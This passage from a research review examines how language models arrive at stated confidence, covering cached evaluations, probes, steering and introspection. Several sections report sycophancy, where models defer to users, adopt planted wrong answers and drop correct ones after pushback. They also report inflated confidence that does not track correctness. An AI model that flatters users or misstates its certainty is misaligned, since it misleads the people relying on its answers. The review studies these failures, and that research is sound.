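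That 40% weakens the case against just-in-time computation. The tokens of the request can also attend to the answer, and by then the model has at least begun to process the request, so it could form a judgment there without the final colon attending to the answer. The experiments rule out a judgment computed entirely at the colon, but they don't rule out some computation while the model processes the request. Kumaran and colleagues call caching the dominant route in the settings they studied, not the only one. They also caution that information can move between tokens in layers before a block begins, so a block that has no effect is weak evidence.

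### More than token probability

Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. This comparison somewhat favours the activations, because they contain thousands of numbers and could also reflect other things, such as the topic. Probes could also read confidence from the control token, although changing that token had no effect.

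Random variation in the ratings can't explain why token probabilities predicted them so poorly. The ratings the model gave when it first answered correlated at 0.63 with its later ones, so they accounted for about 40% of the variation in the later ones. If stated confidence were mainly a linear report of token probability, the probabilities should have accounted for much closer to 40%.

The researchers also tried steering, patching and averaging at the token immediately before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. None of these interventions affected stated confidence. A probe at that position explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break in the same analysis. These results are evidence against the model basing its stated confidence on a direct readout of the signal that started the answer.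 The evidence is weaker for longer answers, because the model computes the probabilities for their later tokens at later positions.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is neither a simple readout of token probability nor a reconstruction after the fact. They have good evidence that the model evaluates its answer, and caches the result, before it is asked for its confidence. But the timing doesn't establish what the evaluation is based on, which could still be superficial cues such as how familiar the names in the answer are. They also did not test whether framing changes the cached state.

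### Replications, and a model that reasons first

The line break also played a specific role when Gemma stated its confidence as a percentage instead of a class, and when it answered mathematics problems or MMLU questions. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern, though steering had less effect.

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, is the most relevant replication for current assistants. Patching and swapping activations at the line break affected its stated confidence, but replacing the activation there with an average did not. Probes could read confidence increasingly well along the reasoning text, and about as well at the end of it as at the line break. The model could apparently retrieve its confidence from other places, so the line break in a reasoning model can carry the evaluation without being necessary for it. About 92% of Magistral's ratings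 were "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence answers to study.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model can evaluate its answer without estimating whether the answer is right. Kumaran proposes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. In his experiments, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. A separate prompt then presented the answer again, and the model chose whether to show it to a user or abstain. The main tests covered four models without reasoning, on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and on MMLU-Pro.

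The analysis compares how well each confidence measure predicts two things, whether the model abstains and whether its answer is correct. A positive gap means that the measure predicts abstention better:

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ten classes | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated, number | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
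| Calibrated answer probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, while answer probability predicted both about equally well. The median for stated numbers excludes one test where, in more than 98% of cases, Gemma 4 gave 100.

The standard abstention prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The pattern remained when Kumaran removed this warning. It also held in four reasoning models on up to four benchmarks, where the gap was positive in 15 of 16 tests, with a median of +0.16. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability did in four of the seven tests where answer probability was available. The probability of a single answer token may poorly reflect the model's uncertainty after a long chain of reasoning.

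This kind of gap can arise even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever it would state a confidence below 60%. Its stated confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if it predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.65.

Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that answer probability can predict linearly. In the models without reasoning, what remained of the class ratings still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). He argues that if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, only noise would remain, which should predict neither.

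Stated confidence could still be an estimate of correctness, because the same error could affect both the rating and the later decision. For example, a model that overestimates how much it knows about football will state high confidence in its football answers and commit to them, whether they are right or wrong. After controlling for answer probability, its stated confidence will predict commitment but not correctness. The results show that stated confidence and later decisions share something unrelated to correctness, but not whether it is a readiness to commit or a persistent misjudgment of correctness.

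The two also come from similar prompts, which show the model its earlier answer and ask it to judge that answer. Answer probability is instead measured as the model answers. This difference may explain some of the closer match.

### The later decision inside the model

Kumaran then probed Gemma 4 31B's activations immediately after the answer, before the abstention prompt appeared. A probe at layer 38 predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best AUROC for predicting correctness was about 0.66. The two stated measures and answer probability together predicted abstention with an AUROC of only about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that those three measures lacked. At the last token of the question, the probes' AUROCs were only 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness.

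The decision is, unsurprisingly, easier to predict than correctness. The same network later makes that decision from the same question and answer, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have learned. The more useful finding is that much of the information appears only after the answer.

Steering experiments provide evidence that confidence signals inside a model affect whether it abstains. An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed that steering a model along a direction derived from answer probability changes how often it abstains. Kumaran derived one direction from stated confidence and another from answer probability in Gemma 4, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. Steering towards low confidence along what remained of the stated-confidence direction still made the model abstain more often. Steering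 towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering along what remained of the answer-probability direction also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision to abstain can draw on both signals.

### Are accuracy and stated confidence separate?

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the directions in a model's activations that correspond to accuracy and to stated confidence. They used base and instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To find the accuracy direction, they asked each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activation at the end of the prompt. In the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, so the activations contained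 useful information about the model's chance of being right before it began to answer.

A second probe predicted stated confidence, and its weights were almost at right angles to those of the accuracy probe. Researchers express such relations as a cosine, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The following values include those from the experiments on commitment:

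| What the directions represent | Model | How researchers found them | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and stated confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe weights | Below 0.04 |
| Accuracy and stated confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Differences between averages | Up to 0.26 |
| Accuracy and stated confidence, when the prompt also asks for a solution | Qwen2.5-7B | Differences between averages | As low as −0.63 |
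| Correctness and later abstention | Gemma 4 31B | Probe weights | −0.01 |
| Stated confidence and answer probability | Gemma 4 31B | Differences between averages | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| Stated confidence and answer probability | Gemma 3 27B | Differences between averages | About 0.80 |

Changing the method moves the cosine between accuracy and stated confidence from almost 0 to 0.26 in the same model. Two quantities can also be correlated when their probe weights are at right angles. For example, one number in the activation might track accuracy and another might track stated confidence, and the two might tend to rise together. If each probe used only its own number, their weights would be at right angles.

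Miao and Ungar therefore compared ten directions for accuracy with ten for stated confidence. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its ability to predict stated confidence. Removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its ability to predict accuracy. The best-matched combinations of the two sets correlated at no more than 0.40 in any layer. These results are much stronger evidence than the cosine was that the two probes rely mostly on different information.

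But the models rated their confidence without giving an answer, because the prompt asked how sure they were that they could solve a problem and told them not to solve it. Their ratings were therefore closer to Hart's feeling of knowing than to confidence in an answer already given, and a cached evaluation of the answer could not have contributed to them.

The value of −0.63 comes from a prompt that asked for a confidence score followed by a solution. Miao and Ungar call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging confidence. However, they report using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned about anything. At most, the instruction to solve the problem changed how the model represented its confidence.

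The researchers could also change a model's stated confidence by steering its activations. On mathematics problems, steering moved Mistral 7B's average stated confidence from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%, depending on the direction and strength. They found the steering direction by comparing activations for the same question under 11 instructions, such as one telling the model to be extremely uncertain of its mathematical ability. Using the same question controls for difficulty, but the instructions differ, so the direction may partly represent being told to sound confident or cautious.

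Finally, the researchers used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each reply. Expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that models have the right information but fail to read it out. The claim that models have the information is well supported. But the improvement comes from a probe that the researchers trained on the model's measured accuracy, so it shows only that an outside observer can access the information. It doesn't show that the model has a process for reading out that information which fails.

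### Components that push confidence up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence to particular parts of two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one, and asked for its confidence. They measured the effect as the average logit of a set of high confidence numbers minus the average logit of a set of low ones. They then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to this difference.

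Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced about 70% or more of the effect, and keeping more raised this to over 85%. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers. In Qwen, most of the important components were in layers 24 to 35 of 36, and eight of the top ten for one set of questions recurred in both of the other sets. Only three components were in the top ten for both stating confidence and retrieving the answer.

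The researchers then repeated the analysis in Qwen with other replacement answers. In one example, the question asks for Henry Feilden's occupation and the model has wrongly said "architect":

| Replacement answer | Example | Average change in the logit difference | Overlap with the original top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "politician" | −8.50 | 10 |
| Right answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 | 9 |
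| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase | "board game" | −8.68 | 7 |

The right answer lowered confidence about as much as a wrong or absurd one. Zhao and colleagues infer that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is true. This fits the finding that models state more confidence in answers presented as their own.

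Direct readout could also explain a fall in every row, because the model had not chosen any of the replacements and presumably gave them lower probabilities than its own answer. But under direct readout, the fall should have been much larger for "board game" than for "politician", and the falls were nearly equal. This is some evidence against direct readout, at least for these questions.

This finding comes from a limited set of questions, because the researchers analysed only cases in which substituting the right answer had sharply lowered the model's confidence. In other cases the substitution raised confidence, and the top ten components were entirely different and included more attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry out attention. A model may therefore have one set of components that favours its own answer and another that responds to whether an answer is correct.

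Zhao and colleagues also checked three other wordings of the confidence request. "How certain are you that it is correct?" retained eight of the top ten components, a question about a scale from 0 to 100 retained seven, and "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" retained six. Rewording the request appeared to change the size of the effect more than its location, with falls ranging from 3.35 to 10.63.

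Steering to weaken the top ten components improved calibration substantially. In Llama, it reduced calibration error on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.020, although an ordinary statistical correction of the stated numbers did slightly better in a similar comparison. The study reports no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the lower stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones any better. Moderate steering worked best in most tests, and stronger steering usually made calibration worse.

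These components act at the end of the prompt, whereas the cached evaluation is stored just after the answer. The two findings could describe successive stages, in which a model retrieves an evaluation and then inflates it while choosing a number. Qwen2.5 7B would be a good model for testing this because it shows both effects, but neither study traced the path from the cached evaluation to these components.

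### What training adds

Part of the mechanism behind stated confidence exists before a model is trained to act as an assistant. When Miao and Ungar took steering directions from base models and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions, stated confidence still moved as intended. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it ranged from 11% to 96%, compared with an average of 88% without steering. Instruction tuning therefore seems to build on a representation of confidence that the model learned by predicting text. Kumaran suggests that later training may reward caution or assurance without tying either closely to correctness, but his experiments do not test this.

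If a model's stated confidence draws on the wrong information, further training might teach it to use better information. The agreement among a model's repeated answers is a natural training target, since Xiong and colleagues found it far more informative than a stated score in some settings. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a preregistered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B on this target. The planned method gave a negative result. The paper's "rescue" method was chosen only afterwards, so it needs a new test before it can count as evidence that such training works.

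## Does a dissociation show that confidence is reconstructed from cues?

It is tempting to conclude from these experiments that a model works out its confidence from the conversation, much as Koriat's students judged their memory by the letters that came to mind. The argument runs as follows:

1. If stated confidence is a direct readout of an internal signal, a change of prompt that leaves the signal alone also leaves stated confidence alone.
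2. Framing changes stated confidence but leaves the signal alone.
3. So stated confidence is not a direct readout of that signal.
4. If stated confidence is not a direct readout, the model reconstructs it from cues when asked.
5. So the model reconstructs its stated confidence from cues.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, but it concerns only the signal that researchers measured, while line 4 covers other signals too. The best evidence for line 2 comes from *Not One Belief*, in which stated confidence fell on 51 questions while sequence likelihood rose. This result doesn't rule out that the model reads its stated confidence from whatever it stores after its answer.

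Premise 4 also has a problem of its own, because a model can draw on an internal signal and a cue at once. Suppose that $z$ is the model's internal evaluation of an answer, $k$ is 1 when the prompt contains an insult and 0 otherwise, and the stated confidence $c$ follows

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c}=z-0.5k .$$

For an answer with $z=2$, the model's stated confidence is 88% without the insult and 82% with it. This is a dissociation, but differences in stated confidence between questions still come entirely from $z$. To show that confidence is reconstructed, researchers would also need evidence that the judgment forms after the request and that the cue affects the judgment itself, not just how the model expresses it.

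A dissociation gives reconstruction some support, but it doesn't favour reconstruction over other explanations that predict it equally well. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that someone starts by assigning a probability of 30% to direct readout, 30% to reconstruction and 40% to other explanations. If a dissociation has a 5% chance of occurring under direct readout and an 80% chance under everything else, observing one lowers the probability of direct readout to about 3%, and raises reconstruction to about 42% and the other explanations to about 56%.

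### Six other explanations

A model might evaluate its answer well but lose that information when it chooses a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes of hidden states that reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on items where stated confidence was near chance. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, the model gave most of its probability to the top score even in uncertain cases. The lossy channel that Zhang and colleagues describe could work this way. If so, a cue should change only the stated number, and a bet on the same answer should stay the same.

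A simple distortion, such as inflating every value, would keep the answers in the same order of confidence. Ghosh and colleagues set a correlation of 0.60 between formats as the minimum for a stable underlying quantity, but found at most 0.25. Ties near the top of the scale could explain part of the shortfall. To explain the rest, a distortion would have to reorder the answers.

Kumaran and colleagues defend the view that stated confidence comes from a cached evaluation of the answer that is richer than token probability. If so, stated confidence should change only when the cached state does. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so nothing the user writes later can alter the state stored after an answer. If "Are you sure?" lowers a model's confidence in its first answer before it has answered again, the original cache alone cannot explain the drop. The drops in *Not One Belief* don't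 settle this, because the model answered again after each message and could have formed a new evaluation.

**Readiness to commit.** If stated confidence reports whether the model will stand by its answer, a cue that changes one should change the other, even if the answer is just as likely to be right as before. Kumaran found that Gemma 4's activations after its answers fell into two clusters along the direction that predicts abstention. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. A cue might therefore move some answers from one cluster to the other instead of slightly lowering confidence on all of them. GPT-4 Turbo is hard to explain this way because it stated 100 for every argument question and then changed 88% of its answers, though a model may be ready to show a user an answer without being ready to defend it.

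Stated confidence could still be a direct readout of an internal signal if the cue changes that signal. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. These changes mainly affect information relevant to the conversation, so a wrong suggestion should have a much larger effect than an unrelated sentence about a toaster. Every measure that depends on the changed signal should also change.

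A user's objection is some reason to doubt an answer, so changing the answer can be a reasonable response to evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the claim's source was described as more accurate. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

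This is roughly how a model that weighs evidence should behave. However, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. The experiment also measured answers, not confidence. If the same explanation covers stated confidence, that confidence should change with the reliability of the source and stay the same after nonsense.

**Deference to the user.** A model might also tell users what they seem to want to hear while its own assessment stays the same. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, cites patching work that traced the behaviour to late layers overriding an already correct representation. But deference should weaken when the user won't see the answer. When Shapira and colleagues told models that only a private grader would see it, the user's false belief had about as much influence as when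 the user would see it. They checked that the models understood the difference, although a habit of deference learned in training could persist regardless of the audience.

Models can also appear to defer when there is no one to defer to. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models moved towards an answer after reading "The answer is X" six times with no speaker named.

Deference and the use of evidence may be the same mechanism. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Among the closed models, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a credible source's position 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5.

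### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole effect and the model gives the same answer with and without the cue. The three cues are nonsense before the question, an empty challenge after the model's first answer, and a wrong suggestion after the first answer. In the last two cases, the model then repeats that answer. Entries with slashes give the predictions for the three cues in that order, and single entries apply to all three. "Open" means that the explanation makes no firm prediction.

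| Explanation | Stated confidence | Answer probability | P(True) | Cached state | Willingness to keep the answer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct readout | follows answer probability | open | open | open | open |
| Cue-based reconstruction | shifts / falls / falls | open | shifts / falls / falls | open | open |
| Distorted wording | shifts / falls / falls | same | same | same | same |
| Richer cached evaluation | follows cached state | open | open | open | open |
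| Readiness to commit | follows willingness | open | open | follows willingness | open |
| State changed by the cue | shifts / falls / falls | shifts / falls / falls | shifts / falls / falls | shifts / falls / falls | shifts / falls / falls |
| Response to evidence | same / falls / falls | same / falls / falls | same / falls / falls | same / falls / falls | same / falls / falls |
| Deference | same / falls / falls | same / falls / falls | same | same | same / falls / falls |
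| Found so far | rises slightly / falls / falls | unknown / unknown / falls | unknown / unknown / falls | untested | unknown / falls / falls |

The last row combines different models, and its averages include questions on which the model changed its answer. Zhang and colleagues found a slight rise in stated confidence after nonsense, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. *Not One Belief* reports the falls in P(True) and in stated confidence after a challenge or a wrong suggestion, all for Qwen2.5-7B. Yao and colleagues found the fall in answer probability when they tested hints. The table's evidence on willingness to keep an answer is that models abandoned many answers after pushback.

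Researchers have filled in the stated confidence column most completely, but it does the least to distinguish the explanations, because most of them predict that stated confidence will fall after a challenge. Nonsense is a more useful test because it should have no effect if the model is responding to evidence or deferring to the user. However, three of the five cells for nonsense are unknown and a fourth is untested.

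When measured by P(True), Qwen2.5-7B rated the wrong answers it had adopted from suggestions as very probably false, which fits deference much better than a reasonable change of mind. But its stated confidence also fell after "Yes, that's correct", and neither deference nor a response to evidence would explain that. The changed answers and the changed confidence may therefore have different explanations.

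### The missing experiment

No study appears to have tested whether any of the three cues changes the cached state. Kumaran and colleagues note in the caching study that they kept the wording of each prompt format fixed, so they could not tell whether an instruction to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently" would change the state stored after the answer or only the later step that puts it into words.

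Their swap method could be adapted to do so. A researcher would show an open model a question with a fixed answer, once after an insult and once after a neutral sentence with the same number of tokens. The researcher would then exchange the activations at the line break after the answer and ask for confidence. Suppose the average stated confidence came out as follows:

| | Neutral sentence in the prompt | Insult in the prompt |
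|---|---|---|
| Line-break state from the neutral run | 80% | 68% |
| Line-break state from the insult run | 77% | 65% |

The insult lowers confidence by 15 points. Moving the line-break state alone accounts for 3 of them, and having the insult in the prompt accounts for the other 12. The most obvious interpretation is that the insult mostly affects the wording.

But this reading could be badly wrong. When Kumaran and colleagues restored the line-break activation after damaging the answer, they recovered only 24.3% of the lost confidence. If swapping that activation also transfers only about a quarter of the insult's effect, a 3-point change from the swap could mean that the insult changed the model's evaluation by about 12 points, with the rest stored at other tokens. The researcher would also need to block attention in two separate runs. One run would stop every token after the line break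 from attending to the insult, so the insult could affect those tokens only through the question and answer. The other would hide the insult from the question, the answer and the line break but leave it visible to the later tokens.

A simpler version of the test also works on closed models. An insult placed after the line break cannot change the state stored there. If it lowers confidence as much as an insult placed before the question, an effect that occurs after the line break is enough to explain the drop. The comparison is imperfect because a remark may have a larger effect when it comes just before the request for confidence.

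A probe for the cached state would be a weaker test than a swap, because a confidence direction found in ordinary prompts might represent something else after an insult. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

If the cue acts late, it may distort only the wording of the model's confidence, or the model may be reconstructing its confidence from cues. P(True) and later decisions could help separate these explanations, because distorted wording should change neither measure. If the cue alters the cached state, stated confidence could still accurately reflect that state. Confidence would then depend on cues without being reconstructed when the model is asked for it.

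### Does sensitivity to cues rule out introspection?

If sensitivity to cues ruled out introspection, people could not introspect on their confidence either. For example, eyewitnesses remember having been more certain once they hear that they picked the suspect. Kumaran draws a similar comparison with second-order accounts, in which people make a choice and then construct the confidence they report from that choice and from cues such as fluency. He leaves open which cues language models would use in this way.

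Whether a model's report counts as introspection depends on the definition. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lightweight definition that requires a causal chain from an internal state to the model's report of that state. Gemma's stated confidence appears to meet this standard, because swapping the state cached after the answer changed the rating.

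*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a higher standard for introspection. The process must give more reliable information about the model's internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. It doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, so some sensitivity to framing is acceptable.

Models can fail this test even when their reports look plausible. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reported their temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. Across the range tested, a model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. A different model could infer the temperature from the same text just as well.

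A similar test could be run on confidence. An outside model would read the same conversation and predict the first model's answer probability or its later decision to abstain. The test should not use answer correctness as the target, because an observer with more knowledge of the subject could predict it without learning anything about the first model's state. If the first model's stated confidence predicted its own state no better than the observer did, the test would provide no evidence of privileged access. But a model that inferred its confidence from private cues, such as how easily the answer came, should still outperform the observer.

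That advantage would not be conclusive either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes privileged access from second-order computation and discusses self-simulation, in which a model internally works out how it would respond and infers the requested property from the result. A model could do this without monitoring the process that produced its original answer.

Under another criterion, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an introspective report must do more than translate an internal state into language. Direct readout, in which a model converts its output scores into a percentage, might not meet this criterion. A separate evaluation of the answer is a better candidate for introspection, even if cues influence it. Evidence against direct readout is therefore not necessarily evidence against introspection.

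*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) provides some direct evidence about confidence reports. Researchers applied real or sham interventions to the internal computation of eight models, then asked each model for a report with a confidence rating. Qwen2.5-7B's reports were right after every sham and wrong after every real intervention. Its stated confidence averaged 0.86 after shams and 0.62 after real interventions, so its confidence carried information that its reports did not. The effect was modest, with an AUROC of 0.647, and only one other model's confidence predicted correctness better than chance. A real intervention might also disrupt the model in a way that lowers its confidence in anything it writes.

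*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues more generally that it is often hard to establish introspection from accurate behaviour alone, so mechanistic evidence matters. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers changed hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed. Framing experiments instead change the text and let the internal state respond, while the proposed swap would vary both the text and the internal state.

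Even if a model's stated confidence depends on an internal state, it may not describe the state it seems to describe. Kumaran concludes from his results that a number that reads as a chance of being correct may partly express readiness to commit. Keeling and Street (2024) raise a more basic doubt in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They argue that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, meaning degrees of confidence in propositions, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models have credences, the techniques researchers use may not measure them correctly.

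The four measures in *Not One Belief* moved differently on the same answers, so they cannot all be good measures of a single degree of confidence. If a model has no single degree of confidence in an answer, researchers must decide which signal its stated number should follow before they can call the effect of a cue an error.
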